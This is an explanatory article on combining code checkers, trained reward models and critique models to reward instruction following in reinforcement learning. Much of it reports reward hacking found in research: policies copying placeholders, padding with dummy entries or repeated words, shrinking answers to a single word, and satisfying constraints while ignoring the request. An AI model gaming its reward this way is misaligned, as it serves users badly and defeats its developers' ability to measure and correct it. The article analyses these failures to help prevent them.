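# Combining deterministic verifiers, trained reward models and critique models to reward instruction following

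## What must the reward measure, and which three sources supply it?

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, each answer gets a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. For a maths problem with a known result, a program can compute the reward by comparing the model's result with the known one. Instruction following is harder to score, because users attach conditions to the work they request, and a program can check only some of them. One design therefore draws the reward from deterministic verifiers (small programs), a trained reward model (which rates overall quality) and a critique model (a language model that reasons about the answer in text). *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), the technical report on an open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University,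 names all three as one feedback system.

### The request and its constraints

An instruction typically has two parts. The *request* is the task the user wants done, and the *constraints* are the conditions the answer has to meet. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) grade the two separately, as *response quality* and *constraint satisfaction*, and show that an answer can score high on one and low on the other. In one of their examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given a request alone and wrote a proper explanation, which a panel of language models graded 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the same request also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This answer fully meets the constraint, but its quality grade was 2.00.

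Sometimes an instruction puts the two parts in conflict. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A usable recipe repeats "the" and "add" and probably "mascarpone", so the writer has to either make the recipe less usable or break the rule. A reward that measures only one part will always favor that part.

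Yoon and colleagues put the point as an equation. Write x for the request, c for the constraints and y for the answer. By Bayes' rule, the best answer to the whole instruction is the one that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The first term is high when the answer meets the constraints, the second when the answer is a likely reply to the request taken alone. A reward built only from constraint checks covers the first term and omits the second. (Likelihood is itself a rough stand-in for quality. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded it directly, the policy drifted towards repeated phrases, which are very likely and useless.)

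Constraints also differ in what it takes to check them. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls a constraint *hard* if simple rules or code can verify it, and *soft* if verifying it requires understanding the meaning. "Hard" does not mean difficult here. For example, "write in more than 400 words", from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the IFEval benchmark, is a hard constraint that is easy to satisfy. Which constraints count as hard also depends on how much checking code programmers are willing to write. Peng and colleagues treat only length, format and keywords as hard and leave everything else to a language model, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues wrote Python checks for constraints such as a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences.

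The following prompt will serve as the running example:

> Write an email of 80 to 120 words telling a customer that a refund is delayed. Use the word "invoice" exactly twice. Keep the tone warm, and do not blame the customer.

| Part of the prompt | Kind | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer that the refund is delayed | request | reading the email |
| 80 to 120 words | hard constraint | counting words |
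| "invoice" exactly twice | hard constraint | counting matches |
| Warm tone | soft constraint | reading the email |
| No blame on the customer | soft constraint | reading what the sentences imply |

A list of forbidden words doesn't work as a hard constraint for the last row. It would miss "The account number on your form was wrong", which blames the customer, and would wrongly reject "This is in no way your fault" because it contains "fault", the most obvious word to forbid.

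### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it as π(y | x; θ), the probability that a model with parameters θ produces answer y to prompt x, where x is the whole prompt, including its constraints. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the full answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A *sampled answer* is one draw from this distribution. Two draws for the refund prompt will normally give different emails, and training depends on that variety.

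Most of the experiments on rewards for instruction following use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set out. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of G answers from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Peng and colleagues, like Pyatkin and colleagues, used 16. Every answer i receives a reward r<sub>i</sub>, and the algorithm converts it into an *advantage*:

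$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. In the standard form, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a third use of "invoice" lowers an otherwise good email's reward below the group's average, the update makes the good sentences less probable along with the bad one. The original algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

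If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The policy learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all four answers earn 1, or all four earn 0, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

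In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They found complete collapse in 28–45% of training batches when they trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths with pass-or-fail rewards. Across 245 training runs, the collapse rate early in training accounted for about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Some of that correlation must reflect the choice of model and problems, since a small model trained on very difficult problems will both collapse often and finish with low accuracy. The mechanism applies to any task, but the percentages may not carry over to instruction following, where a prompt with several constraints can earn partial credit.

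When several scores are added together, a source that gives all sixteen emails the same score has no effect on the advantages, because a constant added to every reward raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. Only the other sources affect which emails the training reinforces. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, sixteen emails whose rewards differ only in the second decimal place push the policy about as strongly as sixteen whose rewards run from 0 to 1, even if the small differences are noise. As He and colleagues show, the squared advantages in a group sum to Gσ²/(σ + ε)², where σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This sum is close to G for any σ well above ε.

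### The three sources

A *deterministic verifier*, or *checker*, is code that takes an answer and the settings of a constraint and returns pass or fail, always with the same result for the same answer. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives a typical example. The user asks for tips on managing stress, in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The checker receives one identifier for bullet lists and one for word counts, with the values 3 and "less than 100", and returns true or false for each. The reward is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Running the code requires no call to a model, so nearly all the effort goes into writing it, and language models can now do much of that. Peng and colleagues had one generate their checks and found almost no errors when they reviewed the code by hand. For the refund email, checkers can check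 the word count and the two uses of "invoice" but nothing else, so an unrelated 100-word text with "invoice" at either end would pass.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for overall quality. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person has seen two answers to the same prompt and picked one. Zeng and colleagues offer a pair that happens to be close to the refund prompt. A student asks how to respond to a professor about a late assignment; the preferred answer drafts a polite apology, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. From many such pairs the reward model picks up what people tend to prefer. The usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

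$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Since the formula uses only the gap between two scores, a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this suits GRPO, which also works by comparison.

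Most of the work for a reward model comes before the run, when people make the comparisons and the developer trains the model on them. During the run, the model takes up memory and must process each sampled answer. But it can judge qualities that no checker can, ranking two drafts of the refund email by how well they break the news and how they would strike the customer. Because it combines everything into a single number, nobody can tell from the score whether a low-ranked draft was cold, vague or forty words too long.

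A *critique model* is a language model that takes the instruction and the answer, reasons about them in text and ends with a verdict. Researchers also call it an LLM judge, an LLM verifier or a generative reward model. Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, which returned 1 if an answer met all the soft constraints and 0 if it did not. This source takes the most compute during training, because the model has to write out its reasoning for each sampled answer. With the roughly 22,000 prompts in their dataset and 16 answers to each, one pass over the data would require up to 352,000 verdicts. To reduce the compute, they checked all the soft constraints of a prompt in a single call, and they later trained a 7-billion-parameter model for the same task. On the refund email, a critique model can judge the warmth and the absence of blame. It can also judge whether the email mentions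 a delayed refund at all, if the developer asks it to, but a model instructed to check only the soft constraints may pass an email that leaves the refund out. Critique models are poorly suited to counting, since Peng and colleagues found language models particularly inaccurate on length and keyword constraints.

### Why a fixed score invites reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a narrower formal definition, which requires the true reward to fall. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, while the *proxy* is the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

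Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never gives more reward to a result the owner likes less. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out when together they matter no more than any single thing it keeps. A reward from checkers alone fails this test badly on the refund email, because it leaves out the news of the delay, the tone and the blame, and keeps only a word count and two occurrences of "invoice".

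Even a carefully designed proxy can be hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that their standard for an unhackable proxy is strict. The result shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, not that training will find it. For a finite set of policies, some safe and useful proxies do exist.

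Whether training finds the harmful way to raise the reward depends on how it searches. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every practical reward compresses a many-sided goal into a simple score, so many different answers get the same score. It applies this idea to preference-trained reward models, AI judges and programmatic checks. The survey calls the idea a hypothesis, and it is better at sorting known cases than at predicting new ones, but it fits the arithmetic of GRPO well. Suppose a padded, empty email and a considerate one in the same group both pass the checks. They get the same advantage. But the padded kind is easier to get right, so it passes and receives a positive advantage more often, and the model gradually comes to write mostly padded emails.

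The argument applies to a score that stays fixed while the policy changes, but a developer can also update the score. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on the policy's recent answers during the run, with 10% of older data mixed in. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator may then converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

The reason to use three sources is that each misses different failures. The padded email that passes both counts should get a low score from a reward model trained on human preferences, and a critique model should flag that it isn't warm. But the sum of the three scores is still a single reward, so the theorem applies to it too. Unless the combined reward reproduces the true ordering exactly, it remains hackable in the formal sense, and combining sources can at most make the harmful moves rarer or harder for training to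 reach.

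## What can deterministic verifiers check, and how do models exploit them?

Deterministic verifiers are the easiest of the three reward sources to study, because anyone can read the code and see why an answer passed. Researchers have also run experiments that show what a policy learns when verifiers are its only source of reward.

### One function per constraint

Programmers usually write one short function for each type of constraint. For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues wrote 25 of them and built 541 prompts around them. The functions check constraints such as word and sentence counts, required and forbidden keywords, JSON output, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 more for their benchmark, IFBench, and another 29 for training. Many of theirs check stranger constraints, such as whether every word has a prime number of letters or each sentence contains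 more alliteration than the one before.

The refund email needs two functions:

```
function word_count(answer, low, high):
    words = split answer at spaces and line breaks
    return low <= length(words) <= high

function keyword_exactly(answer, keyword, n):
    words = split lowercase(answer) at every non-letter
    return count(words equal to keyword) == n

results = [ word_count(email, 80, 120),
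            keyword_exactly(email, "invoice", 2) ]
```

Even this short code contains decisions that the user never made. The keyword function counts "invoice's" as a use of the word but not "invoices", while a plain search for the string "invoice" would count both. An email with one "invoice" and one "invoices" fails the function above but passes the plain search, and the prompt doesn't specify which result is right. Some checks are also approximate. One IFBench constraint requires words to alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables, but a program can only estimate syllable counts from English spelling, so a deterministic checker can give the same wrong result every time it runs on a response.

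### Strict and loose matching

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text then break an exact match, so the checker rejects an answer it should accept. To reduce these *false fails*, Zhou and colleagues added a *loose* mode beside the *strict* one. Loose matching can remove the asterisks, the first line and the last line. It tries every combination of these three edits, including none, and accepts the answer if any of the eight resulting versions passes.

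On the refund prompt, a model might write "Sure, here is the email you asked for:" above an email of 118 words. The strict check counts 126 words and fails it, while the loose check removes the opening line and passes it. But the loose check also passes a 124-word email if the greeting line has at least four words, because removing that line brings the email within the limit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge such *false passes* and use the loose score to complement the strict one. In their tests, the loose check raised GPT-4's share of fully correct prompts modestly, from 76.9% to 79.3%. False passes are a greater risk in training, where a policy could learn to put its surplus words in the line that the checker ignores. *AM-Thinking-v1* uses the strict check for its reward.

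### All-or-nothing or partial credit

When a prompt has several constraints, the developer must combine the pass or fail results into one reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, as AM-Thinking-v1 does. Yoon and colleagues reward the fraction of constraints met, and Peng and colleagues also take an average. An email of 100 words with three uses of "invoice" meets half its constraints, so it gets 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.5 under averaging.

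All-or-nothing credit matches what the user wants, but it often gives the policy nothing to learn from. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the policy meets each one 60% of the time, independently. Then only about 8% of answers meet all five, and in roughly 27% of groups of sixteen answers, none earns a reward. Olmo 3's developers discard these groups and sample new prompts to fill the batch. Partial credit avoids most of this waste, but it lets a policy earn four-fifths of the reward without ever meeting the hardest constraint.

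### Where the code comes from, and how it goes wrong

Writing checks by hand limits how many types a developer can cover. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) automated the work by having a language model add constraints to an existing instruction and update the matching checks, some of them scripts and some questions for a model to judge. A model then attempted the new instruction several times, and the instruction and its checks entered the training set only if the share of passing attempts fell within a chosen range. This filter removes trivial prompts and contradictory ones, which no answer can pass. Without the filter, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 79.1% on IFEval after training, instead of 83.7%. The filter should also catch a checker that rejects everything, but not one that is only slightly too lenient.

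Hand-written checks have bugs too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists several in IFEval. One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but its checking function accepts only the letters a to z. Another requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the settings passed to the checker require fewer than six. A few such errors shift an evaluation score slightly, but in training the second error would reward the policy every time it disobeyed the prompt. Still, a programmer who finds such a bug can fix it in a few minutes.

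### Training on checkers alone

Pyatkin and colleagues call their method IF-RLVR, reinforcement learning for instruction following with verifiable rewards. To build the training data, they take ordinary requests from the public dataset behind the Tülu 3 models and append one or more constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and their own 29 training types. A table of conflicts prevents contradictory combinations. They also widen the range of the settings, so that a prompt may ask for more sentences than any test prompt would. Most of their experiments use 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum over its n constraints,

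$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i,$$

where v<sub>i</sub> is the result of check i, and m<sub>i</sub> and w<sub>i</sub> are a multiplier and a weight for that constraint. With equal weights, R simply counts the constraints met. A prompt with five constraints can earn more than a prompt with one, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any such difference in scale.

Their main test started from Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model already trained on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization (DPO).

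| Benchmark | What it tests | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | constraint types that also occur in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | constraint types absent from training | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | answers to ordinary requests, rated by a language model | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 68.7 | 68.9 |

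The gain on IFBench matters most, because the policy never trained on those constraints. On IFBench's word-level constraints, such as the one about prime lengths, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though no test prompt has more than three.

Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight, which is fair for mathematics and knowledge but hardly for AlpacaEval 2. The earlier round of preference training had raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 33.5, and IF-RLVR then lowered it by 12.2 points, more than half of that gain.

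In one of their sample outputs, the prompt is a word problem about finding a flower shop's most profitable price. It also requires at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four unrelated keywords and six highlighted passages. The overtrained model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers against the prompts with the constraints removed, and the model scored lower after the training than before. They suggest adding a reward model's score to the reward to counter this.

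### How policies exploit the checks

The checkers in the flower-shop case had no bug, yet they accepted an answer that met every constraint but ignored the request. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar failure in a task where a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier tests only whether the answer labels those examples correctly, so an answer can pass without containing a general rule.

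Guo and colleagues sorted the exploits they saw in instruction following into four patterns:

- The model copies a placeholder, for example "<<title>>" when the user asked for a title in double angle brackets.
- It fills a list with dummy entries.
- It repeats a character or word until it reaches a required count ("p p p").
- It copies section markers and writes no sections.

To measure how common these exploits are, they wrote trap prompts that invite them, and detectors that look for them in the answers. The detectors never affect the reward, so training doesn't push the policy to evade them. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with rewards from scripts alone, its hack rate, the share of trap prompts on which at least one detector fired, peaked at 65.7%. Because the prompts invite exploits, this figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. It could also be too low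 for the trap prompts, since the detectors find only patterns that someone thought to list.

Another exploit, missing from the list, is to write very short answers. Many constraints apply to every word or sentence, so each additional word is another chance to fail. If a policy gets each word right with probability 0.99, independently, a 300-word text passes about 5% of the time and a 10-word text about 90%. A reward based only on the check therefore favors very short answers, unless another constraint sets a minimum length, which makes padding the easier solution, as in the flower-shop answer.

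Yoon and colleagues observed this shortening in training. When the reward came from checkers alone, the average answer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, shrank from 485 tokens to 152. In one example, a user asks for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. Before training, the model wrote a reasonable short explanation, which passed the check and scored 7 out of 10 for quality. After training, its whole answer was "config", which also passed but scored 1.

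### How large the damage is

To find out how general the problem is, Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. They trained on the 95,373 prompts released by Pyatkin and colleagues and tested on IFBench. Code scored constraint satisfaction, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded response quality from 1 to 10 by how well an answer served the request. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but response quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

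Constraints may themselves lower quality. An explanation in which no word may occur more than five times will probably be worse than a free one, and a trained model that obeys more often will lose quality this way more often. This may account for some of the average 2.05-point drop in quality on prompts where the original model failed the constraint and the trained model passed. But quality also dropped by 1.26 points on prompts where both models passed, even though the original model's better answers had already satisfied the checker.

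The grades come from a language model, which has its own biases, but other tests gave mostly similar results. Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks that score answers against written criteria, some of which no program could check. IF-RLVR beat the original model in only 14 of 45 comparisons. For Tülu 3, accuracy on format questions rose from 51.4 to 55.4, but accuracy on questions about the answer's usefulness and factuality fell from 58.9 to 50.0. Training had better results for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the strongest of the five settings on most of these measures. On AdvancedIF, one of the three benchmarks, the share of its answers that satisfied every criterion rose from 41.1% to 44.6%. The damage may therefore depend on the model as well as the reward, but five settings are too few to say how.

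The standard penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model offers little protection against reward hacking. Guo and colleagues still saw high hack rates with the penalty on. Yoon and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on Qwen3-1.7B. The strength that fully restored quality also removed almost all of the gain in constraint satisfaction, which was 23.0, compared with 22.2 before any training.

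### The term the checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues trace the decline in quality to the term that a checker's reward omits, the likelihood of the answer given the request alone. Without the logarithms used in the previous section, their decomposition is a product. For a request x with constraints c, the probability that an ideal model gives answer y is proportional to

$$p(c \mid y, x) \cdot p(y \mid x).$$

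The constant of proportionality is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on which answer is best.

When the constraints are hard, as these two counts are, code can determine whether a finished email meets them, so p(c | y, x) is either 1 or 0. The ideal distribution is then the ordinary distribution of replies to the request, with every failing reply removed. One could sample from it by drafting many emails about a delayed refund, ignoring the constraints, and keeping only those with 80 to 120 words and two uses of "invoice". Since p(c | y, x) is 1 for all the emails kept, their relative probabilities depend only on p(y | x). A reward from checkers gives all of them the same score, and it gives that score to texts that would almost never appear among the drafts, such as a hundred words of filler with "invoice" in it twice.

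Yoon and colleagues measured this omission by computing how likely the trained model's answers were under the original model, given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the geometric mean probability per token fell from about 22% to about 0.3%. A lower likelihood doesn't prove harm by itself, because a good answer to an odd constraint is also unlikely given only the request, but the quality grades and the length of the answers fell too. Their remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus for answers whose likelihood stays within a normal range.

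### The same pattern in released models

Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of released Olmo 3 checkpoints on IFBench, each pair taken from before and after the reinforcement learning stage of a full-scale training run. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers to the requests. Its answers were also less likely given the request without the constraints.

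In the Olmo 3 report, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFBench score rose from 34.4 before reinforcement learning to 47.6 after 750 steps and 68.1 after 2,300, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 78.6 to 74.2 and then 69.1. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFBench score rose from 28.3 to 41.6, and its AlpacaEval 2 score also rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1. Repeated AlpacaEval runs have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the smaller model's increase is close to the noise, while the larger model's 9.5-point fall is well outside it.

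These runs can't isolate the effect of checkers, because only about 29% of the roughly 105,000 prompts were instruction-following prompts with checkers. The rest were mathematics, code and general chat, and a language model scored the chat. The larger model's decline is more worrying in one respect, because it happened even though part of the reward was for the quality of chat answers. But those scores applied only to the chat prompts, and on prompts with constraints the reward still came from checkers alone.

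Yoon and colleagues also tested current frontier models on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a panel of judges. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models tested both with and without constraints answered the plain requests well, but adding a constraint lowered quality, most of all for the models that satisfied the most constraints. One example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered a request for an explanation with five numbers, as described in the previous section. The pattern fits reward hacking, but this comparison can't establish the cause because the models come from different companies and differ in much more than their reward.

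It makes IFBench scores harder to interpret. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, so "No. 0 1 2 3 4," earns full marks there. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, is stricter in its own evaluation and doesn't count an answer as compliant if it is incoherent or in the wrong language, even if its word count and keywords are right.

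### Why developers keep checkers

A developer can use checkers to score sixteen answers to each of 100,000 prompts with almost no compute beyond that needed to generate the answers. Pyatkin and colleagues ran 2,000 training steps in about a day on eight GPUs.

Deterministic verifiers are also repeatable, so they add no random differences to the scores for GRPO to magnify. If a checker gives two emails different scores, the emails must differ in some way that the code tests. The checks are also precise. A 121-word email fails a 120-word limit, however warm or confident it sounds.

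The policy also learns to follow instructions better when trained with deterministic verifiers. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and checks to compute rewards for GRPO and to select pairs of good and bad answers for DPO. Starting from Tülu 3 8B DPO, the GRPO run reached 89.7 on IFEval and the DPO run 79.7. The gap was much smaller on IFBench, 30.6 against 29.3. Pairs with one good and one bad answer were hard to find, because the models that supplied the answers tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones. GRPO doesn't need such pairs, since the checker scores each of the policy's own attempts, however hard the prompt.

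Dropping the checkers would lose this signal on the constraints where it is most accurate. But checkers can't rank the answers that pass, so the reward needs a quality score from another source to rate a considerate refund email above a hundred words of filler.

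## What does a trained reward model add, and where does it err?

A reward model can provide the quality score that checkers lack, because it learned from people's choices between answers. It also makes errors that checkers don't, and different reward models tend to make the same errors.

### Training on preference pairs

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs one number instead of the next word. To fit the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each choice, averaged over all pairs. With r⁺ for the preferred answer's score and r⁻ for the other's, the loss on one pair is

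$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}}.$$

Suppose a person prefers a warm refund email to a curt one, but early in training the reward model scores the warm email 0.5 and the curt one 1.5. The gap is −1, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the warm email leads by 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. At a lead of 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change the model.

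Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each person perceives an answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley and Terry. This assumption treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared taste, so if some customers like short emails and others like detailed ones, the reward model learns a compromise.

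The formula uses only the gap between the two scores in a pair, so each reward model can end up with a different overall level of scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum or median of several reward models' scores meaningless. They fixed the level by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

### What the single number captures

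People who compare two refund emails read each one in full, so their choices also reflect qualities that nobody wrote down as a constraint, such as whether the email sounds like something a company would send. A reward model trained on those choices can learn these qualities.

A trained reward model learns human preferences imperfectly. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on new pairs from the same data. On average, the models agreed with the human label 66% to 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts and 67% to 69% for assistant replies. Even this modest accuracy helps when choosing among many candidates. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of a batch of sampled summaries, its pick beat an ordinary sample 85.3% of the time. That figure may be too high, because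 the comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

### Long, listed and polished answers

Reward models also respond to style. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind VERIF, tested six of them on the chat portion of RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard setting, which pairs a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, the models picked the correct answer between 19.9% and 35.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they were favoring the wrong answers. In the normal setting, where the correct answer has no such stylistic disadvantage, they scored between 72.6% and 82.7%.

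Training a policy against such a model can amplify a preference that is faint or doesn't show up in the data at all. In the assistant data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning with most of the reward models they tried, about half of the answers did. In the summary data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and the trained policy doubled the length. Whether summaries grow or shrink depends on what the reward model measures. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. On the refund prompt, a reward model that favors length would push the email past 120 words, where a checker would stop it.

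These errors grow as the policy changes. A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, but the policy soon writes answers unlike any of them, and the training pairs don't determine how those should be scored. The 25 models of each size had nearly equal accuracy on familiar data, but two models that started from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different answers, out of 16 samples, more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will score the answers it trains the policy to write.

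### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the standard experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model substitutes for human judgement and labels preference pairs, which are used to train a smaller proxy model. A policy is then trained to maximise the proxy's score, while the gold model scores the policy's outputs separately. The proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score rises at first and then falls.

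For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score is back at its starting level at e·d*, about 2.7 times as far out. A developer who overshoots the peak by that much has lost everything the reward model had to offer.

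Larger policies were no more prone to over-optimisation than smaller ones. A KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the same curve fits DPO-type training methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't cure overoptimization and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, their law explained 97% to 99% of the variance. All of these experiments score general preference, so they don't estimate how soon a reward model fails on prompts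 with many constraints.

### Do reward models share their errors?

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores, which may help if the models err on different answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three ways to combine scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023): taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models give a padded refund email scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.2, and all five give a considerate one 0.8. The padded email has the higher mean, 1.0, because one model badly overrates it. Its lowest score is 0.1, so the second rule picks the considerate email. The third rule does too if the variance is multiplied by 0.1. None of the rules helps if all five models overrate the padded email.

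Eisenstein and colleagues examined how often that happens. They compared two kinds of five-model ensemble, one whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and one whose members also had different pretraining seeds. The summaries picked by the first kind beat ordinary samples 87.3% of the time and those picked by the second 90.0%, against 85.3% for single models. Models with a shared pretraining run also gave overly high scores to the answers the others ranked highest, so models trained more alike shared more errors. But outputs drifted towards lists and long summaries even with the more diverse ensembles, because all five members rewarded the drift.

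Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why with a short calculation. Write each evaluator's error as c + u<sub>j</sub>, where c is an error common to all J evaluators and u<sub>j</sub> is evaluator j's own, independent of the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

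If both variances are 1, five evaluators reduce the total from 2 to 1.2, and adding more cannot bring it below 1. The common error is absent from the second formula, so evaluators can agree closely on an answer they all overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a common error from the evaluators' scores alone. Detecting it requires an outside measurement, and they suggest pairing sources that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the ensemble. Their experiments are small and mostly on school mathematics. There, an ensemble of five overstated the quality of its chosen answers less than single evaluators did, but the answers it chose were only slightly better.

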